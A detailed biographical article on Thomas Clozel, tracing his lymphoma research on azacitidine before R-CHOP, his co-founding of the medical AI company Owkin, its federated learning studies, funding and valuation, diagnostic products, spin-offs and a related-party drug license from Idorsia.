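# Thomas Clozel: from hematologist to co-founder and chief executive of Owkin

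## Medical training and lymphoma research in Paris and New York

Thomas Clozel is a French physician who specialized in hematology-oncology, which treats cancers, including those of the blood and lymph system. His parents, Jean-Paul and Martine Clozel, founded the Swiss drug company Actelion. He treated cancer patients and did laboratory research before moving into AI, and other doctors continued to test the main idea from his research long after he left the laboratory. In 2016 he and the machine-learning researcher Gilles Wainrib founded the medical AI company Owkin, which Clozel runs as chief executive.

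### Training and hospital posts

Most of the dates in Clozel's early career come from one weak source, Torre's *Thomas Clozel*, a recruitment website profile labeled "0% verified", and some of them are inconsistent. The earliest entry is a rotation in the movement disorders unit of the Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, dated 2004 and 2005 in the profile's job list but 2006 in its education list. From January 2006 to December 2012, Clozel was a resident physician in the public hospitals of Paris, where he worked in clinical hematology, internal medicine and public health.

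Clozel's research on lymphoma began in 2009, when he started a research master's degree at what is now Université Paris Cité in September and joined Ari Melnick's laboratory at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York as a research fellow in November. Both the degree and the fellowship concerned drugs that make lymphoma cells easier to kill with chemotherapy, so he probably did the work for the degree in New York. On his Torre profile, the fellowship ends in September 2012 in the job list but in 2011 in the education list. His Paris residency is listed as continuing throughout these years. This would be consistent with research leave, but the profile has no note on the overlap.

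The place where Clozel did his research is better documented than the dates. The bibliographic record of *Mechanism-based epigenetic chemosensitization therapy of diffuse large B-cell lymphoma* (2013), by Clozel, Yang and colleagues, lists his affiliation as hematology and oncology at Weill Cornell Medical College. This is the main paper of his research career. The other publications on his profile cover subjects as varied as bladder cancer and herpes encephalitis in children. One, from 2012, concerns azacitidine, which is used to treat certain bone marrow disorders and is also central to his lymphoma work.

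In November 2012 Clozel returned to the Paris region, where he spent two years as a "clinical assistant professor" at the Henri Mondor university hospital in Créteil. French hospitals have no post of exactly that name, and his profile gives only the English title. Judging by the dates, he was probably a *chef de clinique-assistant*, the usual job for a specialist straight out of residency. These doctors treat patients at a teaching hospital and teach medical students on a fixed-term appointment, normally for two years at first. If so, the post was a normal early step in a French academic career, well short of a permanent professorship. The profile lists nothing further until June 2016, by which time Clozel had turned from medicine to building a company.

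### Lymphoma, methylation and the 2013 paper

Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma (DLBCL) is a fast-growing cancer of B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. It accounts for about 30% of non-Hodgkin lymphomas, a large family of lymph cancers, and about 80% of the aggressive ones, according to Caloian, Cristian and colleagues (2025), in *Epigenetic Symphony in Diffuse Large B-Cell Lymphoma*. The standard first treatment is R-CHOP, which combines rituximab, an antibody that attaches to B cells, with three chemotherapy drugs (cyclophosphamide, doxorubicin and vincristine) and the steroid prednisone.

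R-CHOP cures most patients, and the research problem is how to treat the rest. *Combinatorial epigenetic therapy in diffuse large B cell lymphoma pre-clinical models* (Pera, Tang and colleagues, 2016) puts the share with a complete and lasting response at roughly 60%. When the disease resisted treatment or came back, about half of patients responded to a second round of chemotherapy and only about 20% survived long term. Patients who did not respond to the second round lived four months on average. These were the outcomes when Clozel was working, before doctors could treat some relapses with CAR T-cell therapy, in which a laboratory re-engineers the patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer.

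The Weill Cornell group investigated whether DNA methylation caused resistance. In this process, enzymes called DNA methyltransferases attach small chemical tags called methyl groups to one of the four letters of DNA. Methyl groups on a gene's promoter, where a cell starts to read the gene, usually switch the gene off. Methylation is reversible and does not change the DNA sequence. In cancer cells, it often silences genes that would restrain their growth.

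This matters for chemotherapy because the drugs damage the cell, but the cell must then respond by shutting itself down. *Priming With Azacitidine Can Chemosensitize DLBCL Patients, Achieve Good Responses* (Levitan, 2013) quotes a passage from the paper in which Clozel and his co-authors pointed out that most chemotherapy depends on the same pathways of cell death and maturation that a cell disables as it becomes cancerous. A lymphoma cell that has silenced those pathways can survive the damage. If methylation silenced them, a drug that removes the methyl tags should make the cell vulnerable again.

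Clozel is joint first author of the paper, which appeared in *Cancer Discovery*, and is listed first of 22 people, followed by ShaoNing Yang. *Mechanism-Based Epigenetic Chemosensitization Therapy* started from the observation that DLBCL cells that resist chemotherapy carry abnormal patterns of methylation, which is only an association. The researchers then exposed resistant cells for a long time to low doses of methyltransferase inhibitors, drugs that block the enzymes that add methyl tags. They kept the doses low to reprogram the cells without killing them outright. Afterwards the cells were sensitive to doxorubicin, one of the three chemotherapy drugs in R-CHOP, and the effect held in living animals without major toxicity.

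The researchers next looked for the genes responsible and found nine that repeatedly showed excess methylation in resistant lymphomas. SMAD1 mattered most, because the cells regained their sensitivity only if it was switched back on. This is the strongest part of the argument, since it ties the effect to a particular gene, whereas a general loss of methylation could have worked in many ways. SMAD1 belongs to a signaling pathway that can push a cell toward death. Pera and colleagues, from the same group, later described the treated cells as entering a state like senescence, in which a cell stops dividing.

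### Azacitidine before R-CHOP in twelve patients

The same paper reported a phase I trial, the earliest stage of testing in people, used mainly to find a safe dose. The 12 patients had newly diagnosed DLBCL and a median age of 65, and 11 were in the high-intermediate risk group. Each received azacitidine, one of the methyltransferase inhibitors, for five days at 25, 50 or 75 milligrams per square meter of body surface, followed by standard R-CHOP.

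Levitan reported that 11 of the 12 patients went into complete remission and that 10 were still in remission after a median of 13 months. The longest follow-up among those 10 was 28 months, according to The ASCO Post. Two of the 10 patients given the highest dose had serious side effects. One had a flare-up of hepatitis C, and the other had a prolonged low count of neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria. The patient with hepatitis stopped both azacitidine and rituximab after two cycles and later relapsed. Methylation of SMAD1 fell in all six patients for whom the researchers had biopsies from before and after azacitidine.

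A trial like this can establish whether doctors can give the combination, at what dose, and with what side effects. The biopsies also showed that the drug reached its target in human tumors, which many phase I trials do not show. But the trial cannot show whether azacitidine improved anyone's outcome, because every patient also received R-CHOP, which works well in most people by itself, and there was no control group on R-CHOP alone. The numbers are also very small. The 95% confidence interval around 11 remissions in 12 patients runs from about 62% to almost 100%. If R-CHOP alone would have put three in four such patients into remission, a group of 12 would still have 11 or more remissions by luck about one time in six.

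Accounts differ on who led the work. Levitan wrote of investigators "led by Thomas Clozel", which is a common way to refer to a first author. Cornell Lymphoma's *Pretreating DLBCL with Targeted Therapy Improves Patient Outcomes*, a post from Weill Cornell's lymphoma program, names the oncologist Peter Martin as leader of the trial and Leandro Cerchietti as senior investigator. (The post mistakenly calls it a phase 3 study.) In a 2018 interview, Targeted Oncology's *Expert Discusses Promising Efficacy of Oral Azacitidine in High-Risk Lymphoma*, Martin credited the laboratory findings to Melnick, Cerchietti and their colleague Rita Shaknovich. Most likely, Clozel did much of the bench work, which was also the subject of his master's degree, under senior scientists who had set the direction, and Martin ran the trial.

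### Later trials by other researchers

Clozel had no part in the trials that followed. Martin and Cerchietti continued the work, and their first report after 2013, written with Pera and other colleagues, described combining azacitidine with vorinostat. Vorinostat blocks a different set of gene-silencing enzymes, the histone deacetylases. Clozel's master's project had covered both classes of drug. The two drugs worked better together than separately in cell lines and mice. But of 18 patients whose lymphoma had resisted treatment or returned, most after several earlier therapies, one had a partial response and three had stable disease. The researchers stopped the trial early because the combination did little and patients tolerated it poorly.

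That result is weaker evidence about Clozel's 2013 claim than it seems, because the claim was about preparing cells for chemotherapy and the patients received none during the trial. Seven of the 18 later had further treatment. Two of them had complete responses and three others clearly benefited, although five of the seven had been resistant to their last therapy before the trial. Pera and colleagues warned against reading much into seven very different patients, some of whom may simply have had milder disease. The group also tested the approach in mice with human lymphoma tumors. Decitabine, a close relative of azacitidine, followed by doxorubicin kept the tumors under control. Doxorubicin worked no better after vorinostat than on its own, and no better after both drugs than after decitabine alone. The benefit therefore seemed to come from decitabine, the methylation inhibitor, as would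 be expected from the 2013 paper.

Martin's next trial again used R-CHOP in untreated patients. He replaced the injections, which he had found inconvenient, with a pill that could keep patients on a low dose for longer, in line with the laboratory findings. Patients took oral azacitidine for a week before the first cycle of R-CHOP and for two weeks before each later one. When he spoke to Targeted Oncology in January 2018, only one of the first 33 patients had relapsed or progressed in a median of 10.6 months, and he thought the treatment "might be a real game changer".

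The full results were good but less striking. Of 59 patients, 88% had a complete response and 79% were alive without progression at two years, according to Lymphoma Hub's *Safety and efficacy of oral azacitidine (CC-486) plus R-CHOP* (2021). A quarter had fever with a dangerously low neutrophil count. The two-year figure was 90% among the first 33 patients, who took rising doses, but 65% among the 26 whom Martin's team then added at the chosen dose. The second group included somewhat more high-risk patients, which may explain part of the difference. Chance could explain much of the rest, but nobody can tell without a control group.

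Meanwhile the biological explanation became more complicated, and SMAD1 now looks like one route among several. *Novel drug targets for personalized precision medicine*, a review from 2015, describes a study of 13 patients with biopsies from both diagnosis and relapse, in which the tumors' methylation had changed in SMAD1's pathway. That supports the original finding, though Melnick and Cerchietti also co-wrote that study. Martin's team, however, saw signs of an antiviral immune response in the blood of patients on oral azacitidine. In 2023 a laboratory study, *Epigenetic priming improves salvage chemotherapy in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma*, traced the drug's effect to cGAS-STING, a system that cells use to detect stray DNA. That study used cisplatin, a different chemotherapy drug, so both explanations may be right.

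Only a randomized trial could settle whether patients benefit. SWOG, an American network for cancer trials, opened one in March 2021 for people aged 75 or older with newly diagnosed DLBCL or related lymphomas. All would receive reduced-dose R-CHOP, half of them with oral azacitidine. The plan was to enroll 422 patients and decide after the first 130 whether the drug had shown enough promise to continue, according to Syfrah's *NCT04799275* (2021), a copy of the trial's registry entry.

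Enrollment stopped in April 2025 in what SWOG then called a temporary closure. The plan had allowed for a pause at the decision point. The closure became permanent on April 24, 2026, with 32% of the intended 422 patients enrolled, according to SWOG's *A Phase II/III randomized study of R-miniCHOP with or without oral azacitidine*, which gives no reason. That is about 135 patients, just past the decision point, so the trial reached its first goal but will not go on to the larger comparison of survival. A disappointing interim result could explain the closure, as could a loss of funding or a change in what counts as good treatment. In early May, the timing of the phase II results was still on the agenda of SWOG's *Spring Group Meeting* (2026).

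Cerchietti and others have also tried the drug with chemotherapy in patients who have relapsed. Hess, Wagner-Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Phase I study of oral azacitidine plus salvage chemotherapy*, gave it to nine people with R-ICE, a combination that doctors use to shrink a returning lymphoma before a stem cell transplant. Eight of the nine had relapsed within a year of their first treatment, which is a bad sign. One of the three patients on the higher of two doses died of an infection, and the researchers settled on the lower dose. Four of the eight patients they could assess went into complete remission. All four had transplants and were alive at the last report, three of them without a relapse. These results are better than those of azacitidine with vorinostat, and closer to what the 2013 paper proposed, but Hess and colleagues expected little effect on practice because CAR T-cell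 therapy has become the standard for patients who relapse early.

The best controlled evidence for the general approach comes from decitabine. In the randomized trial GUIDANCE-01, 91% of patients with mutations in the gene TP53, which often make lymphoma hard to treat, responded to decitabine plus R-CHOP, compared with 60% on R-CHOP alone. These figures, reported in the review *Improving Cure Rates for Patients with Newly Diagnosed Large B-Cell Lymphomas*, cover one genetic subgroup and measure response, not cure. In a 2026 pilot study, *A53-Adapted Decitabine-Containing R-CHOP in Newly Diagnosed Diffuse Large B-Cell Lymphoma*, all six patients, who had a similar genetic profile, reached complete remission. All six also developed fever with low neutrophil counts, and the median follow-up was six months. The study has the same weakness as the 2013 trial and half as many patients.

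New treatments are still compared with R-CHOP, and another kind of drug has now improved on its results: epcoritamab, an antibody that brings immune cells into contact with B cells. Adding it to R-CHOP cut the risk of progression or death by 51% in newly diagnosed patients at higher risk, according to OncLive's *Epcoritamab Plus R-CHOP Meets PFS End Point in Newly Diagnosed DLBCL* (2026). Clozel and his colleagues hoped to help much the same patients. Any new trial of azacitidine in this group will probably have to show that adding the drug improves a stronger treatment than the one they tried to improve in their 2013 paper.

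## Founding Owkin with Gilles Wainrib and training AI on hospital data

### Why Clozel left medicine

The only account of why Clozel left medicine is his own, written years later when he was Owkin's chief executive. In *The importance of “I don’t know”* (2021), an essay on Owkin's website, he wrote that as a trainee he had wanted to combine patient care, research and programming. He could do at least the last two in Melnick's laboratory in New York, where a mentor, Olivier Elemento, spent hours teaching him to code. Clozel called himself "terrible at plating cells", but he left wanting to combine medicine and coding with systems biology, the study of how the parts of a living system work together.

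At Henri Mondor, he had no time to do laboratory work or write code. As the chance of combining these with clinical work faded, he became less interested in staying in medicine. He also wrote that treating severely ill blood cancer patients convinced him he could help them more through research.

In a 2026 interview, Pulse 2.0's *Owkin*, he said that as a doctor he had seen technology advance quickly but reach patients slowly, and he criticized the way drug companies develop medicines. This is compatible with his earlier account of a doctor who missed research, but the earlier account is more convincing as a personal motive because the later one is also an argument for what Owkin now sells to drug companies.

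### Gilles Wainrib

Clozel began reading about machine learning, and a friend introduced him to Gilles Wainrib, a mathematician who worked on AI in biology. The Org's *Gilles Wainrib*, an unofficial career profile, lists a doctorate at École Polytechnique, near Paris, followed by a year at Stanford studying random matrices and random processes. He was then an assistant professor of applied mathematics at Université Paris 13 from 2011 to 2014. He held the same rank at the École normale supérieure from 2014 to 2016, in a group that worked on mathematics, neuroscience and machine learning. Owkin's *About us* calls him a professor of machine learning, a slightly higher title than those on his profile.

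Clozel told Pulse 2.0 that Wainrib was the "machine learning genius" and that he himself brought the clinical perspective. Their job titles fit that description, with Clozel as chief executive and Wainrib as chief scientific officer. Inserm, the French medical research institute, also identified Wainrib as scientific director when it announced a partnership with Owkin. In the group's French company, however, Wainrib is president and Clozel is general manager, according to *Gilles Wainrib*, a page on the market-data site Zonebourse.

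According to Clozel, Wainrib had the idea of using federated learning, the technique Owkin became known for. Both men worried about privacy, at a time when consumer genetic tests were becoming popular and companies were starting to treat personal data as a commodity. They named the company Owkin, an anagram of "I know".

### Founding dates

Published accounts date the founding to June, August or September 2016, partly because Owkin has both an American and a French company. Zonebourse's profile of Clozel lists him as founder and chief executive of the American company, Owkin, Inc., from June 1, 2016. His speaker biography for the HumanX conference also says he and Wainrib founded Owkin that June, but this is weak confirmation because speakers usually supply their own biographies. Zonebourse lists Wainrib as starting at Owkin, Inc. on January 1, 2016, which is probably a placeholder for a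 date known only by its year.

August 3 is the only date from an official record. INSEE's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an extract from the French business register, lists Owkin France as active from that day. This date does not establish when the founders started working together or set up the American company.

Zonebourse gives September 7 as the founding date of Owkin France and September 13 as the day both men took up their posts there. A French company can start operating before it enters the commercial register, so September 7 may be the registration date. Goodwin (2020), a law firm that advised one of Owkin's investors, also gives September, the month Wainrib left the École normale supérieure. The simplest reading is that Clozel started in early summer, the French company followed in August, and Wainrib joined full time in September.

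### How federated learning works

Training an AI model to recognize an uncommon tumor requires examples from many patients, and a single hospital rarely has enough. Privacy rules and competition make it hard for hospitals to pool their records. Federated learning lets several institutions train one model together while each keeps its data on its own computers.

*Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes the usual procedure. One site acts as the center and defines a model, whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The center sends a copy to every hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' data, which changes the parameters, and sends back only the new values. The center averages these into one updated model and sends it out again. This repeats until further rounds barely change the model.

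The average usually gives more weight to hospitals with more patients. For example, hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients might return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. The center multiplies each value by that hospital's number of patients, adds the results (20, 120 and 300) to get 440, and divides by the total of 1,000 patients to get a new value of 0.44. An unweighted average would be about 0.37. A real system does this in every round for every parameter in the model, often millions.

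Someone who sees how one hospital's data changed the model's parameters can sometimes reconstruct some of the patient records. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (2026) cites research in which shared updates exposed large parts of the training data. Keeping records inside the hospital therefore protects them only partially, as *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) also notes.

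One remedy is secure aggregation, which lets the center learn the total without seeing what any hospital contributed. In the example, the first two hospitals could agree on a secret random number, such as 50. The first adds it to its 20 and the second subtracts it from its 120, changing both figures to 70. Every other pair of hospitals does the same with its own secret number, so the center receives three disguised figures that still add up to 440. Another remedy, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single patient can noticeably change the result, though this usually reduces accuracy. Hospitals can also encrypt their updates so that the center can do calculations on them without reading them, but this can make training about fifteen times slower, according to *Putting the I in AML* (2026), a review of AI in leukemia.

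These remedies do not address the other main weakness, the differences between hospitals' data. Hospitals use different equipment and record systems and treat different kinds of patients, so a model averaged across them may work poorly for some. In the example, the smallest hospital's value of 0.2 lowered the result by less than 0.03, even though its patients may really have been unusual. Researchers can adapt the shared model to each hospital's patients, which *CITADEL* (2026) calls personalization.

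Someone still has to make the data comparable first. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (2025), a study of heart scans, images varied so much even within one hospital that every site needed its own preparation steps. Hospitals also named their files differently, and each had to buy the same machine for the training.

### Estimating gene activity from tissue slides

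In one of Owkin's best-known early studies, *A deep learning model to predict RNA-Seq expression of tumours*, Schmauch, Romagnoni and colleagues (2020) tested whether a digital pathology model could estimate which genes are active in a tumor from a scanned microscope slide. Pathologists routinely make slides to diagnose cancer, but many hospitals do not routinely measure gene activity directly, which requires sequencing the tumor's RNA. The study did not use federated learning.

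The researchers used public data from 8,725 patients with 28 types of cancer, all of whom had both slides and RNA measurements. They divided each slide into squares about a tenth of a millimeter wide and grouped neighboring squares. Their model, HE2RNA, estimated the activity of every gene in each group, then combined the estimates into one figure per gene for the whole slide. The researchers compared these figures with the measured values. No pathologist had to mark the tumor beforehand. The team trained the model five times, each time testing it on a different fifth of the patients.

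Out of about 31,000 genes, HE2RNA predicted the expression of an average of 3,627 per cancer type better than chance. This figure depended heavily on the number of samples. It was 15,391 for lung cancer, which had 1,046 samples, but only seven for DLBCL, the lymphoma Clozel had studied, which had 44 samples.

Estimates could also be better than chance without being very accurate. For lung cancer, a correlation just above 0.20 was enough, so the estimates could account for as little as 4% of the variation in a gene's activity. Estimates for one immune gene, C1QB, were better than chance in 17 of the 28 cancers, with an average correlation of 0.39, or about 15% of the variation. Estimates this rough could not replace a laboratory measurement of a single gene in a single patient.

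HE2RNA was more impressive at locating immune cells and tumors on a slide. In one liver cancer sample, the researchers selected the 100 squares with the highest predicted activity of genes specific to T cells, a type of immune cell. Those squares held a median of 36 T cells each, compared with four per square across the whole slide. The team also used the model to predict the activity of a gene linked to cell growth on 369 liver cancer slides from Henri Mondor, Clozel's former hospital. Of the 10,000 squares with the highest predictions, 94% lay inside tumors, compared with 57% of all squares.

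The test closest to medical practice concerned microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair that helps predict whether immunotherapy will work. The researchers divided the colorectal cancer patients between two imaginary hospitals. The first had three quarters of the patients and trained HE2RNA on their gene activity. The second used what the model had learned to look for the fault in the remaining quarter.

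This approach scored an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained only on the second hospital's slides scored 0.71. In stomach cancer the gain was much smaller, 0.66 against 0.63. When the second hospital had all the colorectal patients, the ordinary model scored 0.82. Learning from gene activity therefore made up for a shortage of patients, the same problem that federated learning is meant to solve.

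Clozel is eleventh of the paper's 14 authors, which suggests he played a supporting part. Wainrib is last, usually the senior researcher's place, and had co-written the 2018 paper whose method HE2RNA extended. Other groups have since built models for the same task. In *Learning to predict RNA sequence expressions from whole slide images* (2023), Alsaafin, Safarpoor and colleagues reported better performance and faster training with a different design. *Deep learning inference of cell type-specific gene expression from breast tumor histopathology* (2026) presents a system that estimates gene expression separately for nine cell types.

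### Predicting the response to chemotherapy in breast cancer

Owkin used federated learning in real hospitals for a study that *Nature Medicine* published in January 2023. The study was on triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that doctors use to choose hormone treatments and other targeted drugs. Many patients have chemotherapy before surgery, and the researchers wanted to predict from the first biopsy who would respond. The disease makes up about 15% of breast cancers, and the typical published study of it had only 119 patients, according to Owkin's *Breakthrough in medical research published in Nature Medicine* (2023). The only earlier attempt to predict response from slides with machine learning used 122 slides from a single center.

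Owkin and its partners assembled slides and clinical information from about 650 patients at four French cancer centers. According to the longer post published the same day as the press release (Owkin, 2023), the researchers applied federated learning to data from two hospitals. These were probably Institut Curie in Paris and Centre Léon Bérard in Lyon, whose teams the post credits. The press release reads as if the models had trained at all four centers.

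Training across hospitals improved the predictions. According to a summary in *Federated-learning-based prognosis assessment model for acute pulmonary thromboembolism* (2024), they became as good as those of the best existing models, which needed experts to mark up slides by hand. Owkin's announcements contain no accuracy figure. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for triple-negative breast cancer from imaging to multi-omics*, concluded that small groups of patients and too little testing on data from other hospitals still weaken the overall evidence on AI for this cancer.

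Owkin's post also says that the predictions matched those of methods based on ordinary clinical data. This is a modest result for patients, because doctors already have that data. The press release nevertheless said that the models could "accurately predict" the response, which is hard to reconcile with Clozel's statement in his 2021 essay that the company "never, ever oversold".

The study is more important as a demonstration that hospitals could train a model on tissue slides without moving them. Most earlier research had only simulated this by splitting up one dataset, which hides the differences between real hospitals. Working with real hospitals was expensive. HealthChain, the consortium behind the study, had nine partners and a budget of €10 million, which also paid for work on Owkin's federated learning software, Substra. More than 25 people at Owkin took part. Substra records every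 operation so that hospitals can check what happened to their data, but this record does not by itself stop model updates from leaking information.

*Beyond pCR Prediction* (2026), a review of AI for breast cancer treatment before surgery, found no study showing a model trained this way in clinical use. Both of Owkin's announcements name Jean du Terrail, a machine-learning scientist at the company, as lead author, and neither mentions Clozel.

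### MELLODDY

Owkin also took federated learning to drug companies, which keep their data from each other for commercial reasons. In the MELLODDY project, ten of them, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, jointly trained models to predict the effects of chemical compounds. They used more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026). All ten companies got better models, but the gains were small. On one measure, joint training closed about 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score, and on another it closed 2%. At 4%, a model that scored 0.70 alone would rise to about 0.71. The range of compounds for which the models could make confident predictions grew more, by a median of 12%. Owkin presents MELLODDY as a company achievement, and Clozel's part in it is unclear. Drug companies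 have continued the approach. Eli Lilly improves its models with other companies' data through its TuneLab platform, and five companies are running a pilot on biologic drugs such as antibodies, according to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (2026).

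## Investment, unicorn status and the company's products and spin-offs

### The first $72 million

Owkin started with about $2 million in seed money and then took two and a half years to complete its Series A, a start-up's first large funding round. The round opened on January 16, 2018, with $11 million. Otium Capital led it, and Cathay Innovation, Plug and Play and NJF Capital also invested, according to Built In's *Owkin raises $11M in Series A to improve healthcare with AI* (2018).

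Google Ventures, now called GV, added $4.9 million in mid-2018. This brought the round to $15.9 million, according to Global Venturing, but Lovett, in *Owkin grabs $18M more in Series A funding*, gives $18.1 million for the same year. The higher figure probably includes the seed money, which almost exactly matches the difference. GV invested again in March 2019, together with Cathay, NJF and two venture firms linked to the fund manager Fidelity. They did not disclose the amount, but it was probably about $11 million, the difference between the final total and the other investments.

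In May 2020, the French state investment bank Bpifrance led a $25 million extension of Owkin's Series A through its Large Venture fund, joined by MACSF, an insurer for French health professionals. Goodwin reported that Owkin planned to expand into Asia, starting with China. Within weeks, Bpifrance and Mubadala Capital, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, invested another $18 million. This brought the Series A to about $70 million and Owkin's total funding since 2016 to $72 million.

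A Spanish government start-up database lists Owkin's estimated value at this point as $125 million, about 17 times its yearly revenue. It also lists estimated revenue of €1.1 million in 2017 and €9.2 million in 2020. These figures are not audited, but they give some idea of the company's size before Sanofi invested.

### How Sanofi made Owkin a unicorn

On November 18, 2021, the French drug company Sanofi announced that it was buying $180 million of Owkin's shares. Clozel said that this gave Sanofi between 10 and 15% of the company (Rosemain, 2021, *Drugmaker Sanofi invests $180 million in French AI startup Owkin*). Those percentages imply a valuation between $1.2 billion and $1.8 billion, which makes Owkin a unicorn, a privately held start-up valued at more than $1 billion. Owkin (2021) said only that its valuation was above $1 billion. The database lists $1.0 billion, which is probably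 just the threshold, because at that valuation Sanofi would have received 18%.

Sanofi signed a research contract with Owkin on the same day. It agreed to pay $90 million over three years for work on four types of cancer, with further payments if the research reached certain milestones, according to Sanofi (2021). The contract payments bought no shares, so they do not count toward Owkin's valuation or the total invested in the company. At $30 million a year, the contract was worth nearly three times the database's estimate of Owkin's 2020 revenue.

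The contract is also the reason to be careful with the valuation. A venture fund makes money only if its shares gain value, so it has good reason to resist a high price. Sanofi was about to become a major customer and also stood to gain from the research, so it could have treated the deal as a single $270 million purchase and cared little how much of that went on shares. Nothing public shows that Sanofi overpaid, but it is the only party known to have agreed to the new price. The database's estimates imply that Owkin's value rose eightfold in about a year and a half, while the ratio of its value to its revenue rose from 17 to 98.

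Another large drug company soon invested in Owkin as well. On June 7, 2022, Owkin (2022) announced a partnership with Bristol Myers Squibb to design clinical trials, starting with heart disease. Bristol Myers Squibb paid $80 million and could pay more than $100 million more if its drugs passed regulatory milestones, according to BioCentury's *BMS goes deeper with Owkin for data-driven clinical trial design* (2022).

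The $80 million deal with Bristol Myers Squibb is good evidence that drug companies wanted Owkin's work, particularly since Bristol Myers Squibb had already been working with Owkin and chose to spend more. It is much weaker evidence for the share price, because Bristol Myers Squibb was also a customer. The $80 million covered both upfront fees for the trial work and shares in the Series B-1 round, which Bristol Myers Squibb led, and neither company published the split. The financial investors from the Series A don't provide evidence for the higher price either, because they bought their shares before it jumped.

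The mixture of investment and customer fees in the Bristol Myers Squibb deal also affects the best-known figure for Owkin's funding. The deal took the total raised to over $300 million, according to Tech.eu's *French AI biotech startup Owkin gets $80-million shot from Bristol Myers Squibb* (2022). Owkin had raised about $252 million before the deal, so the total can be right only if at least about $48 million of the new money went into shares, or if it includes fees that a customer paid for services.

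No later valuation appears to be public. The Spanish database also lists $1.0 billion for the June 2022 deal, but that figure may be carried over from 2021. Calling Owkin a unicorn today therefore means relying on a valuation that is more than four years old.

### The MOSAIC atlas and the tests that read slides

Owkin spent part of the money on data. In June 2023 it launched MOSAIC, a $50 million project with hospitals in Europe and the United States to analyze tumors from 7,000 patients. The first seven cancers included DLBCL, the lymphoma Clozel had studied in New York. Owkin now lists nine cancers.

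MOSAIC is a "spatial multi-omics" atlas. "Multi-omics" means that researchers measure several molecular features of the same tumor, such as its DNA mutations and gene activity. "Spatial" means that they also record where in the tissue the activity occurs. Ordinary methods grind up a piece of tumor and give an average for the whole piece. They can show that T cells are present, but not whether the cells have reached the cancer or are stuck at the tumor's edge, which can affect whether immunotherapy works. MOSAIC lets Owkin measure where genes are active, which its earlier model, HE2RNA, could only estimate from a slide. Owkin (2024) described its own atlas as the largest of its kind in cancer.

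The money also paid for products that hospitals could buy. On September 2, 2022, Owkin announced that two of its AI diagnostics, both digital pathology tests, had CE-IVD certification, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. This certification lets a company sell a diagnostic test in Europe but does not require proof that the test helps patients live longer. RlapsRisk BC estimates the risk that an early breast cancer will return. MSIntuit CRC looks for microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer, the same DNA repair fault that Owkin's researchers had tried to detect with HE2RNA.

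MSIntuit has the clearer published evidence. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, many of them from Owkin, tested it on slides from 600 consecutive colorectal cancer patients whose data they had not used to build it. They scanned every slide on two machines, because a model can fail on images from a scanner it wasn't trained on. Depending on the scanner, the test flagged 96 to 98% of patients with the fault (its sensitivity), but cleared only 46 to 47% of those without it (its specificity).

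MSIntuit is meant to identify patients who can skip the usual laboratory test. It would be useless as a final diagnosis because it wrongly flags more than half of patients without the fault. About 15% of colorectal cancers have the fault, so among 1,000 patients about 150 would have it and 850 would not. MSIntuit would clear nearly 400 of the 850 and miss between three and six of the 150. The other 600 or so patients would still need the laboratory test, and about a quarter of them would have the fault.

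Whether MSIntuit is worthwhile depends on the hospital. It would save a busy laboratory about 40% of its tests. But the laboratory test is well established and fairly cheap, and a patient it misses could lose the chance of an effective immunotherapy. A hospital also has to scan its slides before it can use MSIntuit, and many still read them under a microscope.

### Bioptimus, Cure51 and Waiv

Clozel also helped start two companies outside Owkin. His speaker biography for the Sifted Summit calls him a "non operational cofounder" of both, meaning he does not run them day to day, and describes them as "reinforcing and accelerating" Owkin's mission.

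Bioptimus builds foundation models for biology, which are large AI models that learn from many kinds of data and that others can adapt to particular tasks. Zonebourse gives its founding year as 2023 and lists Clozel as a founder and strategic adviser. Bioptimus's chief executive, Jean-Philippe Vert, had been head of research and development at Owkin. The company had raised $76 million by January 2025, and Owkin was among its first investors. Cure51 collects data on patients who survived very deadly cancers for much longer than expected, in the hope that their biology will point to new treatments.

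The investment firm Sofinnova Partners led the first funding round of each company, and Clozel's biography also lists him as a venture adviser to Sofinnova. Such ties between founders and investors are common, but they mean that Sofinnova's investments are not fully independent endorsements of the two companies.

Owkin spun off its diagnostics business as Waiv, which has $33 million in funding. Unlike Bioptimus and Cure51, which added new projects around Owkin, Waiv took over existing work, leaving Owkin smaller and able to concentrate on AI for drug research. The split makes commercial sense because a company selling tests to hospitals needs pathologists, regulatory staff and a sales force in each country, and few of them would be much use for selling software to drug companies.

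Owkin's staff fell by nearly 30%, from about 350 in 2023 to about 250 in 2026. Waiv probably accounts for a good part of the fall, since a whole line of business left with it. Bioptimus can explain less, because it was a new company that hired most of its own staff, and Cure51 less still. It is unclear how many people moved to Waiv, so the fall alone does not show whether Owkin was in trouble or had mainly transferred jobs to other companies.

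### OKN4395, a drug from the Clozel family's company

Owkin's first drug to reach patients, OKN4395, came from Idorsia, a Swiss company whose chairman, Jean-Paul Clozel, is Thomas Clozel's father. In 2017 Johnson & Johnson bought Actelion, which Thomas Clozel's parents had founded, and Actelion's drug discovery work passed to the newly created Idorsia.

Idorsia's *Financial Report* for 2024 dates its license agreement with Owkin to April 2, 2024. The agreement gave Owkin worldwide rights to develop and sell a compound that Idorsia called ACT-1002-4391, which BioWorld identifies as OKN4395. Owkin paid $5 million upfront and agreed to pay up to $145 million more if the drug passed development and regulatory milestones, up to $350 million if it reached sales targets, and royalties on sales.

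Idorsia lists the license among its related-party transactions, which a company must disclose because people on the two sides are connected. According to Idorsia's *Financial Report* (2026), its chairman owned 6% of Owkin, Inc. and "is the father of the CEO". He already held 6% at the end of 2023, before the license. When the two companies signed it, he was still Idorsia's chief executive and his son was running Owkin. He became Idorsia's chairman that June.

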